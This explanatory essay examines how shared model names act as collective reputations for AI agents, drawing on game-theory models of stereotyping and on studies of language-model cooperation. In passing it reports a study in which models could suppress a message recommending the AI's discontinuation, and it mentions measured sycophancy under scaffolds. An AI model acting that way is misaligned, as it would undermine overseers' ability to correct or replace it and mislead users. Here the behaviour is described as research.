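Another strong assumption is that observers base a stereotype on a single act. In an article published by Lab Manager, Kawakatsu said that earlier models typically let one action determine a person's reputation, whereas people often look at several and ask whether most of them were good. Observers could judge a category the same way. Suppose one of the 25 agents on a model always refuses and the others always behave well. An observer who judges the model by one act from a random agent has a 4 percent chance of calling it bad, but the chance falls to about 0.5 percent if the observer picks an agent at random three times and goes by the majority.

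People may also be slow to revise a stereotype. Kawakatsu and colleagues cite evidence that people more readily recall information that fits their stereotypes, so one bad act by a member of a well-regarded group might not change an observer's view. In their model, however, such an act immediately changes the group's reputation.

A different approach is to judge a group from the individual records of all its members. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models groups of ten players drawn at random from a population of 60. Each player chooses whether to pay into a common pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally among all ten. A player considers the group good if the share of the other nine with good records reaches a threshold, called the assessment criterion.

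Wei and colleagues tested the leading eight, a set of norms paired with rules for action, including Stern Judging and Simple Standing, that theorists had already found to sustain cooperation between two players. In the new game, all eight sustained some cooperation where contributing would otherwise have been a losing choice. They did best with a moderate criterion. A lax criterion let defectors take from the pot without consequence. Under a strict one, players often justifiably refused to contribute, and others mistakenly thought worse of them for it. With the most suitable criterion, four of the eight sustained some cooperation even when the game multiplied the pot by less than five, so that a player got back less than half of what it contributed.

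This kind of collective reputation summarises individual records without replacing them. In the example of the 25 agents, one refuser leaves 96 percent in good standing, so the category meets any threshold up to that level, and the refuser still has a bad record of its own. However, somebody has to keep all 25 records, and avoiding that work is the main attraction of a stereotype.

Observers might combine what they know about the model, developer and operator of the importer's agent. In *Modelling stereotyping in cooperation systems*, Bedewi, Whitaker and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated agents one or more traits and set its reputation to the average reputation of those traits. When one group shared a single trait and every other agent had a trait of its own, cooperation declined rapidly once the group exceeded 15 agents, because its members could benefit from one another's good conduct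 without helping. When one agent had many traits and shared each with a different agent, cooperation held up until that agent had about 30 to 35 traits. These thresholds are not general limits, because the simulations made cooperation hard to sustain: the recipient of help gained only about 1.4 times what the helper gave up. The results suggest that one widely shared trait harms cooperation more than many traits that each connect only two agents.

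### Stereotypes that follow a strategy

In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, players copy successful strategies from either group, so both groups soon contain the same mix of strategies, and knowing a player's group does not help predict how that player will behave. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which the category is the player's strategy.

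The model starts with a population in which everyone uses one strategy and all reputations are public. The share of players in good standing settles at a fixed level, called the strategy's standing. A rare mutant with a different strategy then appears. When the mutant is the donor, it ignores the recipient's individual record with probability ν and relies instead on the standing of the strategy everyone else uses. If that standing is 0.96, the mutant in those cases treats the recipient as good 96 percent of the time and as bad otherwise.

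Wei and colleagues searched all 4,096 combinations of norm and strategy in which observers and donors can consider both players' reputations. They counted a combination as stable and cooperative if it produced some cooperation and every possible mutant earned less than the residents. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and both error rates at 2 percent, more combinations met these criteria when mutants stereotyped more often.

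| Mutants' rate of stereotyping (ν) | Stable cooperative pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 57 |
| 1 | 60 |

Every pair that was stable without stereotyping stayed stable with it. Stereotyping also meant that a norm could support several stable cooperative strategies, rather than at most one. Of the 35 additional pairs that appear by ν = 1, 18 earn more than 60 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, and the other 17 earn less than half. Some of these populations have high standing but cooperate little, so a good reputation across a population does not prove that its members help one another.

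Eight of the new pairs cooperate nearly as much as the leading eight. Each uses the same norm as one of the leading eight and differs only in what a donor in bad standing does when it meets a recipient in bad standing. Under Stern Judging, the leading strategy refuses to help in that case and its counterpart helps. Without stereotyping, a mutant that refuses can invade a population of the counterpart, because it keeps the payoff it would lose by helping and observers approve of the refusal. According to Wei and colleagues' approximate formula, the mutant can no longer invade if it stereotypes more often than about ν = 0.04.

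The model's setup explains much of this result. Residents always use individual records, and only the rare mutants stereotype. A stereotyping mutant will sometimes help a recipient in bad standing or refuse one in good standing. Under Stern Judging, observers lower its standing for either action, and residents then help it less. Stereotyping therefore puts the mutant at a disadvantage, so it is unsurprising that the stable pairs remain stable and other pairs become stable too. The model does not cover the case where the whole population stereotypes, as in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model.

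Stereotyping also does not help these populations resist unconditional defectors, because a defector never cooperates, whichever record it consults. All the new pairs could already resist defectors, and stereotyping protected them from other cooperative strategies. Wei and colleagues say their result does not justify stereotyping as a social practice, and warn that stereotyping can do harm when it is detached from behaviour or puts individuals in categories they cannot control.

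### Is a model version a strategy or a label?

The two models give a way to think about an AI agent's model version, though neither was built for that. The version would resemble a strategy if its weights largely determined whom the agent helps, and a label if the operator's instructions mostly did.

How a model was trained might predict, to some degree, how it treats others. *SODE* (2026), which examined how language-model agents respond to a partner's public score, found that both reasoning and instruction-tuned models cooperated more with high-scoring partners, but the reasoning models responded more strongly to the score. Brand name seems less predictive, since Pires and colleagues found different norms within both the Claude and the Llama families.

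The prompt also affects how an agent behaves, as Wei and colleagues showed in multiplayer tests of language models. If a shipping company tells its agents never to answer requests from strangers, others can learn the company's policy from their refusals, but very little about the model. If the model got a bad reputation as a result, that reputation would extend to agents whose operators had given no such instruction.

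Researchers could use the donation game to test how closely copies of a model resemble one another. They would give several model versions the instructions of several operators and record how often each combination helped. If helping varied mainly with the version, knowing an agent's version would come close to knowing its strategy, and the version's reputation would help predict what an unfamiliar agent will do. If helping varied mainly with the instructions, observers would learn more from the operator's name.

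## Does a shared reputation invite members to free-ride?

Suppose 25 companies each run one agent on the same model, and each company's instructions largely determine whom its agent helps. Each company has to decide whether its agent will answer strangers' requests. Answering uses a small amount of the company's resources, but all 25 companies share the good reputation it helps to maintain. A company free-rides if it benefits from that reputation without helping to maintain it.

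A simplified example shows the temptation to free-ride. Suppose 25 agents run on the same model, and each loses 1 point by helping. Observers judge the model by one act of one randomly chosen agent, and a good verdict brings every agent help worth 3 points. Each agent has a 1 in 25 chance of being observed, so by helping it raises the group's expected benefit by 3 points in total but its own by only 3/25 = 0.12, which is less than the 1 point it loses.

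In a category of n agents, the helper's own return is 3/n. With two agents the return is 1.5, so the helper gains. With three the helper breaks even, and in any larger category the helper loses. But if all 25 companies decline to help for this reason, each saves 1 but misses the return of 3 it would have received if all had helped.

Members have less reason to free-ride if donors sometimes look up individual records. If donors use the stereotype with probability p, the helper's return in a group of n agents is 3(1 − p) + 3p/n. For 25 agents, this exceeds what the helper gives up as long as p is below about 0.69. In a very large group, the limit is two-thirds. By this simple calculation, members have a reason to free-ride only when donors rely mainly on the group's name.

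### How defectors take over

In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, groups are infinitely large, so one member's conduct does not affect the stereotype. They tested whether cooperation could last by letting discriminators compete with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Players copied whichever strategy earned more. The tests used b = 3, c = 1, error rates of 2 percent, Stern Judging and public records of both kinds.

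When discriminators used only individual records, the population settled on discrimination from a wide range of starting mixtures, but that range shrank as p rose. At p = 0.67 and p = 1, the highest values tested, universal defection was the only stable outcome. Records shared within groups gave similar results.

The model's payoff equations show how quickly the margin disappears. The table covers a contest between discriminators and defectors alone, with free look-ups.

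| How often discriminators use the stereotype (p) | Share of discriminators needed to resist defectors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 1/3 | 67% |
| 1/2 | 94% |
| Above about 0.55 | No share is enough |

The limit is below two-thirds because of errors and because donors and observers sometimes consult different records. When nobody stereotypes, discriminators are in good individual standing 96 percent of the time and a lone defector 6 percent. At p = 0.55, those figures are 82 and 19 percent, so looking up an individual's standing does less to distinguish a discriminator from a defector.

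If everyone relies entirely on public stereotypes, each discriminator earns about 1.88 a round. A lone defector earns about 2.83, because it receives the same help as the rest of its well-regarded group but gives none.

Kawakatsu and colleagues then asked how a careful population could end up in this position. They had three strategies compete: careful discriminators, who never stereotype; stereotypers, who discriminate but always stereotype; and defectors. When looking up an individual record cost 0.1, the careful discriminators could persist from many starting mixtures. When the cost was high enough, stereotypers displaced them, and defectors then displaced the stereotypers. Kawakatsu and colleagues call stereotyping a Trojan horse because the careful discriminators could have resisted the defectors if no stereotypers had appeared.

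The first step in this sequence, the switch to stereotypes, raises everyone's payoff. With an access cost of 1, careful discriminators earn about 0.88 a round. Once they all use stereotypes, they earn 1.88, because they still help one another and no longer have to look anything up. After the defectors take over, everyone earns nothing. An operator who watched only the average payoff would have no warning before the defectors arrived.

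Unconditional cooperators can do the same damage as stereotypers. They avoid the access cost by helping everyone, including defectors, which makes defection profitable. In a supplementary analysis without stereotypers, cooperation survived access costs of 0.1 and 0.2 but not 0.3 or more. A population with a high access cost for records is therefore at risk even without stereotypers if some members are willing to help indiscriminately. Keeping that cost low protects the population against both strategies.

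Players who help only their own group can exploit stereotypers much as defectors do. When Kawakatsu and colleagues replaced the defectors in their model with these players and set a high enough penalty for checking individual reputations, everyone ended up helping only their own group.

### Responding to a group's average conduct

A stereotype based on a single act is an extreme case. In *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, Stewart and Raihani (2023) modeled players who meet repeatedly and respond to the average conduct of everyone they meet from a group. Players rely on how the group has treated them, not on third parties' verdicts, so the model concerns reciprocity between a player and a group.

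Suppose a player deals with n members of a group, and k of them helped it in the last round. It helps a member of that group in the next round with probability

r + s(k/n),

where r is the chance that it helps even if nobody in the group did, and s measures how strongly it responds to the group's conduct. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.9, for example, the player always helps a group whose members all helped. It helps 55 percent of the time if half of them did and 10 percent of the time if none did. Cooperation can last only if r + s = 1, so that full cooperation always meets with full cooperation.

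One defector in a group of n lowers the group's average by 1/n. Outsiders respond by helping every member slightly less, so the defector loses only as much as each member who cooperates. Since it gives up nothing to help others, it always earns more than they do. If players copied only members of their own group, defection would spread. Cooperation survives in this model because players sometimes copy members of other groups, who earn more than the members of a group with a defector in it.

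Stewart and Raihani measure the robustness of cooperation by ρ, the share of cooperative strategies that defectors cannot invade. For large n,

ρ ≈ (1/2)(Gα/n²)(B/C − 1).

Here B and C are the benefit and cost of helping, G is the number of groups, and α is the rate at which players copy members of other groups. A cooperative strategy is safe from defectors only if r is below ρ, so ρ also limits how forgiving players can safely be.

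With ten groups, α = 0.5 and B/C = 5, the formula becomes 10/n², which gives 0.1 for groups of 10 and 0.004 for groups of 50. By this formula, making the group five times as large makes cooperation 25 times less robust. The approximation is rough for groups of 10, where the exact expression gives 0.07, but the exact value for groups of 50 is also about 0.004. In groups of 50, players who help even 1 percent of the time after a round in which nobody helped them are too forgiving to keep defectors out.

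No strategy in this model is permanently safe. While everyone is cooperating, a forgiving player behaves exactly like a strict one, so forgiving strategies can spread by chance until defectors are able to invade. The population therefore alternates between long periods of cooperation and long periods of defection. Stewart and Raihani approximate the long-run rate of cooperation as

ρ² / [ρ² + β(1 − ρ)²],

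where β is a constant that they estimated numerically, equal to 0.0011 when B/C = 5. With the exact values of ρ, players cooperate about 84 percent of the time in groups of 10 and about 1 percent of the time in groups of 50.

They call a stereotype positive if a player is more likely than not to help a member of the group. They found that positive stereotypes last in groups of up to about 10 members when B/C = 5 and up to about 50 when B/C = 20. These limits are approximate. The paper gives α in inconsistent forms. Setting α to 0.5 with ten groups closely reproduces the limit of 50, but it gives a limit nearer 16 than 10 when B/C = 5.

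For AI agents, n would be the number of agents running on a given model that one company's agent deals with, which could be far smaller than the number in use. A freight company that regularly trades with eight such agents could keep a favourable view of the model even if thousands of others were running elsewhere, provided it relied on its own dealings. Stereotypes became less favourable when Stewart and Raihani let players judge a group by the whole population's average experience of it.

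### Pessimism and sudden shocks

A positive stereotype can coexist with what Stewart and Raihani call negative judgement bias. They measure bias by comparing a player's chance of helping a group with the share of the group that helped the player. A player who matches the group's conduct has no bias, one who helps more is optimistic, and one who helps less is pessimistic. In the example with groups of 10, the average bias is about −0.12 on a scale from −2 to 2, even though players help 84 percent of the time.

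Stewart and Raihani's (2022) preprint of the same title shows where this number comes from. During periods of cooperation, the strategies that survive are slightly optimistic, by 0.07 on average. During periods of defection, they are very pessimistic, by 1.07. Weighting these figures by the time spent in each kind of period gives −0.12. This is a long-run average, and doesn't mean that players help a group while thinking badly of it. It does imply that pessimism appears before cooperation has become rare. As groups grow and ρ falls, the average bias always turns negative before the stereotype does.

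A fall in the value of cooperation can turn a favourable stereotype into an unfavourable one. Stewart and Raihani let players adapt how many others they knew individually and how finely they divided the rest into groups. Remembering people individually took more mental effort than stereotyping them. When that extra effort was greater, players stereotyped more people, in larger groups. They also did so when cooperation was more valuable, because large groups could then sustain it. When the researchers cut the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation (B/C) from 5 to 2.5 and kept the groups as they were, positive stereotypes became negative across a range of effort levels.

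In the example with groups of 10, the same cut reduces ρ from 0.07 to 0.027 and long-run cooperation from 84 to 17 percent, even though no member's character has changed. Groups of this size are small enough to sustain cooperation when help is worth five times its cost, but too large when it is worth two and a half times its cost. Stewart and Raihani expect cooperation to recover if players can redraw the groups, and they recommend encouraging people to adapt their stereotypes rather than trying to abolish them. This is harder to apply to AI agents if the only available label is a brand name, since strangers may then have no finer categories to use.

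### Inheriting a bad name

In both of these models, a group's reputation depends on recent conduct. The economist Jean Tirole, in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), examines reputations that outlast the people who earned them. He treats a group's reputation as the sum of its members' individual reputations, which outsiders observe imperfectly. Members have an incentive to maintain the group's name only if outsiders can see something of what individuals have done, but outsiders who could see everything would not need the group's reputation.

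The working-paper version, Tirole (1993), sets out a model in which each supplier meets a new buyer in every round. A buyer who trusts the supplier offers a valuable job that would go badly if the supplier cheated. Otherwise the buyer offers a safer, less valuable job. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their reputation. A buyer may find out that a supplier has cheated before, but a supplier not known to have cheated could be honest or could be a cheat nobody has caught.

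The same group can settle into a pattern where opportunists behave honestly or one where they cheat. If they behave honestly, buyers trust anyone without a known offence, which makes a clean record worth keeping. If they cheat, buyers distrust even members with clean records, so members gain nothing by being honest. Tirole concludes that members have more reason to protect their own reputations when the group's reputation is good. A good group reputation therefore lets members free-ride when buyers use it in place of individual records, but it can make honesty more valuable when buyers consult both.

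Tirole then supposes that cheating becomes exceptionally profitable for one round, and every opportunist cheats. They keep cheating afterwards, because their earlier cheating may be exposed anyway and they have less reputation left to protect. Over time they leave and new suppliers replace them. Buyers cannot tell a newcomer from an older supplier whose cheating has stayed hidden, so they distrust both.

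A hypothetical example shows why newcomers may cheat too. Suppose a trusted supplier earns 10 more per round than a distrusted one, cheating earns an extra 3 per round, and a buyer has a 50 percent chance of discovering a past offence. Each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. In a trusted group, a supplier who always cheats gains 30 in total and loses 45 through lost trust, so honesty is more profitable. After the shock, suppose buyers would need at least 12 rounds to trust the group again even if every newcomer behaved well. A newcomer who cheats during those rounds gains 21.5 and loses at most 14.1 afterwards, so newcomers cheat and the number of suppliers with past offences does not fall. The next newcomers face the same 12 rounds of suspicion and make the same choice, so the group's bad reputation persists after everyone involved in the original episode has gone.

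A short crackdown doesn't help. If enforcement stops all opportunists from cheating for one round, newcomers still face 11 rounds of suspicion. They gain 20.6 by cheating and lose at most 15.7. In this example, the crackdown would have to last at least three rounds before honesty could be the better choice. A reputation is easier to lose than to recover in Tirole's model, though he presents this as an example, not a general law. The 1996 article also derives the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

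The permanent effect depends on buyers not knowing how long a supplier has been active. If they could see that a supplier arrived after the bad episode, they would have no reason to suspect it of taking part. The same might be true of AI agents. Suppose a company deploys its first agent on a model a month after other agents on that model misbehaved. Strangers who see only the model's name could suspect the new agent too, but a start date they could verify would give them a reason to treat it differently.

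### Members who choose separately

All of these results assume that members choose separately. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, a single player can switch to defection while the rest of its group continues to help. Stewart and Raihani test each population against one player with a new strategy, and Tirole's opportunists each weigh only their own gains and losses. In each case, the member that misbehaves keeps the whole gain and the other members bear some of the harm.

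The 25 companies at the start fit this description because each writes its own agent's instructions. A company that tells its agent to ignore strangers saves 1 per request and expects to lose only 0.12, since the other 24 agents behave as before. The calculation would be different if one decision changed how all 25 agents behaved, as it might if they were copies of a model whose weights largely determined whom they helped. Each agent would then save 1 by refusing and lose 3.

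## What changes when the members are copies of one model?

Shared weights affect both the members' incentives and how much an observer can learn about the rest from one agent. For example, they affect what an observer can infer about the importer's agent from last week's refusal.

### What one refusal implies about the other agents

Suppose the shipping company expects an unfamiliar agent to refuse a reasonable request 1 percent of the time. Call such a refusal a failure and its expected rate m. All instances of a model version have the same failure rate, but the rate differs between versions and the company doesn't know it. Let r be the correlation between the failures of two instances of the same version. If every version fails equally often, r is 0. If each version either always fails or never does, r is 1. In general,

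r = (variance of the failure rate across versions) / [m(1 − m)].

After one instance fails, the expected rate for the others is

m(1 − r) + r.

Later observations change the estimate again, by an amount that depends on how failure rates vary across versions. A common assumption is that the rates follow a beta distribution. The estimate is then calculated as if the company had already seen (1 − r)/r observations, a share m of them failures. When r and m are both 0.01, that is 99 observations with 0.99 failures. One real failure makes it 1.99 failures in 100 observations, or about 2 percent. If 100 successful requests follow, the estimate falls to 1.99 in 200, or about 1 percent.

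| r | After one failure | After one failure and 10 successes | After one failure and 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 8.4% | 1.0% |

When r is 0.5, the stock is one imaginary observation, so the company's opinion changes a lot after the first failure and recovers quickly afterwards. The order of the observations makes no difference, so a company that had seen 100 successes before the failure would also arrive at about 1 percent. One refusal therefore justifies a large change of opinion about a version only if the observer has seldom dealt with it. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, by contrast, each new act replaces the group's reputation, no matter how many good acts came before.

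The calculation assumes that the 100 successes come from a mixture of operators. If they all came from one company's agents, they would mostly be evidence about that company.

### How much of an agent's conduct comes from its model?

The correlation r is also the share of the total variation between agents that comes from differences between versions, so studies that divide variation among its causes give rough estimates of r. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) did this for creative tasks. *Stable Personas* (2026) did it for models playing people with different levels of ADHD symptoms, using the models' self-reports and observers' ratings.

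| Measure | Share due to the model | Share due to the prompt or persona |
|---|---|---|
| Originality in creative tasks | 41% | 36% |
| Fluency in creative tasks | 51% | 4% |
| Symptoms in the model's own report | 0.3% | 92% |
| Symptoms as observers rated them | 2.6% | 90% |

If we treat the model's shares as values of r, they range from 0.003 to about 0.5. The low values come from an experiment whose instructions specified the trait that the researchers measured, while the creative prompts left more to the model. The low values are probably the better guide if companies tell their agents how to treat strangers, but r could be much higher if the instructions don't mention strangers.

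Cooperation games provide similar evidence. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in social dilemmas, where each player gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. In one set of results without step-by-step reasoning, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in nearly every round, however many past rounds it could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 percent of the time when it could see 80. In a population of only these two models, r would be about 0.005 with the short history and 0.6 with the long one. Two models are too few for a real estimate, but the amount of history an operator lets an agent keep can evidently determine whether the model's name helps predict cooperation.

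Operators also write the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any request. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of such instructions in 628,653 trials with 23 models. They put the models in 11 scenarios where they could do something that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI, and varied 12 features of each scenario independently. The largest influences included a stated goal in the system prompt, instructions to avoid acts that people would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers adjusted them until they did. The results are therefore better evidence about what changes the rate of misconduct than about how often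 it happens in ordinary use.

Some changes to a prompt matter much more than others. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) found that rewording the request for a decision had no credible effect on cooperation. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran repeated dilemmas in English and Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes had as much effect as the choice of model. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), agents decided how much of a sum to give away. The system prompt associated with Grok made Gemini, GPT and Llama models substantially more generous, while Claude's made little difference to any model.

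Differences between models can persist when the prompt changes. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested nine models under four system-prompt conditions on behaviours such as leaving important decisions to the user. The prompts changed the scores, but the gap between the leading models and the rest remained.

An agent's behaviour also varies with its scaffold, the tools and software around the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models with and without scaffolds in 60,112 evaluations. The scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in safety scores, while the choice of test explained 15.1 percent. But that small average combined large effects in opposite directions. One scaffold, which splits a task among several calls to the model, raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 told users what they wanted to hear by 16.8 percentage points and lowered Llama 4's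 rate by 18.8 points. An observer who had seen the models only without the scaffold could not have predicted this. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues on similar grounds that inferring an agent's behaviour from the answers of the model alone rests on an unsubstantiated assumption.

Agents' conduct also changes with the kind of work. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) gave three models an investigation game with the same rules and available moves, set in a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a theft. The setting explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as their assigned personalities did. A model's record from customs queries may therefore be a poor guide to how its agents behave in price negotiations.

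Models have recognisable habits when given the same instructions and tools. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks and recorded 23 features of how they worked, such as whether they asked questions first. A model's profile from a tenth of the tasks matched its profile on the rest 80 percent of the time. Telling Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviours raised their average frequency from 3.6 to only 23.0 percent, so an operator can't change every habit by changing the prompt.

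Copies resemble one another most when they attempt the same task. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, 90 percent of the missions in which at least one failed were missions in which both failed. Moving the second agent to a different model weakened the link between their failures, but choosing a model from a different vendor did not clearly weaken it further. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, were more likely to make the same mistakes. That study compared existing models, and those from the same developer may also be similar in other ways, so the effect of the developer alone is still unclear.

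The 90 percent figure is relevant if the shipping company wants to give one agent the exact request that another copy has just failed to handle. It is not an estimate of r, because some missions are harder than others, and both agents can fail a hard mission even if their overall failure rates are low. For a different request, r is the better guide, and it may be much lower.

Rare failures also tend to keep r low. Suppose half of all versions fail 0.5 percent of the time and the other half 1.5 percent. The worse versions fail three times as often, yet r is only about 0.0025, and seeing one failure raises that version's expected failure rate from 1 to 1.25 percent. For r to reach 0.5, a few versions would have to fail very often and account for most of the failures. None of these studies measures how often agents running the same version refuse strangers when different operators instruct them.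 If such refusals are occasional, r seems more likely to be near 0.01 than near 0.5.

### Who has a reason to protect the name?

The earlier results on free-riding assumed that members choose separately, but instances of a version don't choose their training. If a developer could train all 25 agents to help instead of refuse, all 25 companies would be better off. The developer wouldn't share in that gain directly, but companies would have reason to pay more for a model whose agents get help from strangers, and to leave one whose agents don't. A company can switch models if its current one gets a bad reputation, while the developer loses business from every company that leaves. The developer therefore bears most of the reputational consequences of the disposition it trains.

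A developer has less incentive to train its model well if companies have few other models to choose from, or if strangers judge agents by a broader category. If strangers judged all AI agents as one group, for example, each developer would get only part of the benefit of its own good training and could free-ride on the training done by others.

An operator's incentive to help depends on how many of the 25 agents it runs. An operator with k agents gives up 1 point when one of them helps, and the expected return to its own agents rises by 3k/25. This return exceeds 1 point only when k is at least 9, so a company with ten agents has reason to help, but a company with one agent gets back only 0.12 points and does not. The person who sets an agent's task can also steer it, and has even less to lose than the operator if they use the agent only occasionally.

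Operators have considerable power to act on this incentive, since system-prompt instructions were among the strongest influences in Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, reports that operators can use these instructions to make a model safer or to make it pursue malicious aims. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that users may mistake behaviour that comes from a system prompt for a characteristic of the model.

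A developer could respond by training its model to resist orders to refuse strangers, but companies that want to free-ride may then switch to a competitor's more obedient model. How well a developer can protect its reputation therefore depends partly on how much operators value control over their agents.

### Do models cooperate with agents that decide as they do?

An agent might help without being told to if it expected the other agents on its model to make the same choice. Suppose each of the other 24 would match its choice with probability x. Its return from helping is then 0.12 + 2.88x, and if x is above about 0.31, this exceeds the 1 point it loses by helping. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should count the others' choices, because its own choice doesn't cause them. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, while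 causal decision theory counts only what the choice brings about.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how language models handle this kind of reasoning. They used the prisoner's dilemma as a two-way donation game, in which each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had found that recent models consistently choose not to cooperate in one-off dilemmas like this.

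Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, using a score between 0 and 100 percent. They collected ten decisions from each model at each of 11 scores. In a separate condition, they didn't mention similarity.

| Model | Cooperation with no mention of similarity | Cooperation as the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Practically none | Rose from 0 to 100%, becoming complete at a score between 60 and 80% |
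| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Practically none | Reached 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to 0 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Practically none | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

Six of the nine models switched from never cooperating to always cooperating as the score rose, at roughly the point where cooperating began to serve their own interest. Some models took the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated the expected payoff. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 50 percent if a dissimilar player always refuses, and above 75 percent if it always does the opposite. In their written reasoning, the models nearly always considered their own payoff and rarely the players' joint welfare, which also suggests self-interest. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could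 not affect, and refused to cooperate even when the score was 100 percent.

The responses were less stable than the table suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had stopped cooperating at high scores, but it kept cooperating when Kundu and colleagues said which test the score came from. Most models also relied on the score even when it was irrelevant. When the researchers said that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B discounted it, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent. An operator could therefore exploit these models by sending them a made-up similarity score.

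The experiment doesn't directly test whether agents would protect a shared reputation. The similar agent was the other player in the game, whereas the importer's agent and its fellow members each deal with third parties. Cooperation also became much harder in games with more than two players, and thousands of agents may share a model's name.

A shared name might not have the same effect as a similarity score. Kundu and colleagues cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depended on whether models expected to share the other player's reasoning, not on whether they were the same model. Kundu and colleagues also note that two agents are exact copies only if they have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. The 25 agents have different instructions, so even an agent that bases its choice on shared reasoning has reason to doubt that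 the other 24 will choose as it does.

### When the weights change but the name stays

A developer can replace a model's weights and keep selling it under the same family name. How well the old version's record predicts the new one's behavior depends on how similar the two are, and this varies between families. Song and colleagues scored the similarity of two models' working habits on a scale where 1 means identical. The average for all pairs was 0.80. Pairs within the GPT-5.6, Qwen and Gemma families averaged between 0.91 and 0.93, but the three Claude models, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, averaged 0.77. Their differences in size and generation may have contributed to the lower score.

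In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o sometimes cooperated even when the researchers did not mention similarity, while the later GPT 5.4 mini almost always refused. An observer who judged the newer model by the GPT name would have expected too much cooperation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the Claude 4.5 models reacted much more strongly than earlier Claude versions to a conflict between the AI's goals and people's. In the scenario with the largest effect, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending a requested email. That may have been a reasonable response to the conflict, but an observer would not have predicted the change from the earlier versions' behavior.

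The beta calculation shows how long an outdated reputation can last. Suppose observers start with m = 1 percent and r = 0.01, then see the old version fail once in 1,000 requests, so they expect a failure rate of about 0.2 percent. The developer then releases a version that fails 5 percent of the time. If observers add its results to the old record, their estimate takes an average of about 670 requests to reach 2 percent. If they start a new record, it takes about 33.

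Until observers notice that the new version behaves differently, strangers trust it because of what the old one did. The developer can use that trust to sell a version that is cheaper to run or more willing to follow operators' orders to refuse strangers. Whether this is profitable depends on how much the developer saves before observers notice and how much business it loses afterwards. A developer that plans to sell many more versions under the same name has more to lose.

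Bad reputations carry over too. If the old version failed 50 times in 1,000 requests and the new one fails only 1 percent of the time, observers who keep a single record for both need about 2,900 requests before their estimate of the failure rate falls to 2 percent. During that time, the developer gets little credit for the improvement, so it has less reason to improve the model and a reason to rename it instead.

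Observers could compromise by giving old observations less weight. If each old observation counted as a tenth of a new one, the estimate for the version that fails 5 percent of the time would reach 2 percent after about 96 requests. The best weight would be higher for a family whose successive versions behave more alike.

Starting a new record with each set of weights would not catch every change. *Who Controls the Conversation?* documents several updates that xAI made to the system prompt of its Ask Grok function within one week. Such updates can change how an agent behaves without changing its weights, so an observer who checked only the model version would have no reason to discount the earlier record.

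## Do AI agents judge one another by model family?

An observer that updates its estimate of a model whenever the model's agents succeed or fail is using the model's name as evidence. AI agents may not use names this way. They could ignore them, or they could side with their own model family whatever its members have done, which would make the name a tag rather than a reputation. Two recent experiments provide some evidence. In one, agents saw the names of real model families but had little conduct to judge. In the other, agents had a log of ten rounds of one another's conduct, but their groups had arbitrary names.

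### Factions in games with a shared goal

Del Giudice and colleagues placed 9, 12 or 25 agents in games that the group wins or loses together. The agents ran on fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download, from three to five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM.

In Leader Election, each agent votes for a leader every round and sends a message to two others of its choice. The group wins if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote on whom to remove from the group, and removing an agent takes about two-thirds of the votes. The group wins if it shrinks to the size of its smallest model family before time runs out. Neither game rewards an agent for supporting its own family.

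The researchers varied only the labels. Some groups saw no family names. In others, each agent's instructions included its own family name and those of its peers. A third set saw shuffled names, so that every agent had a false one, and further groups saw colours such as teal and coral instead. The researchers ran each configuration 50 times.

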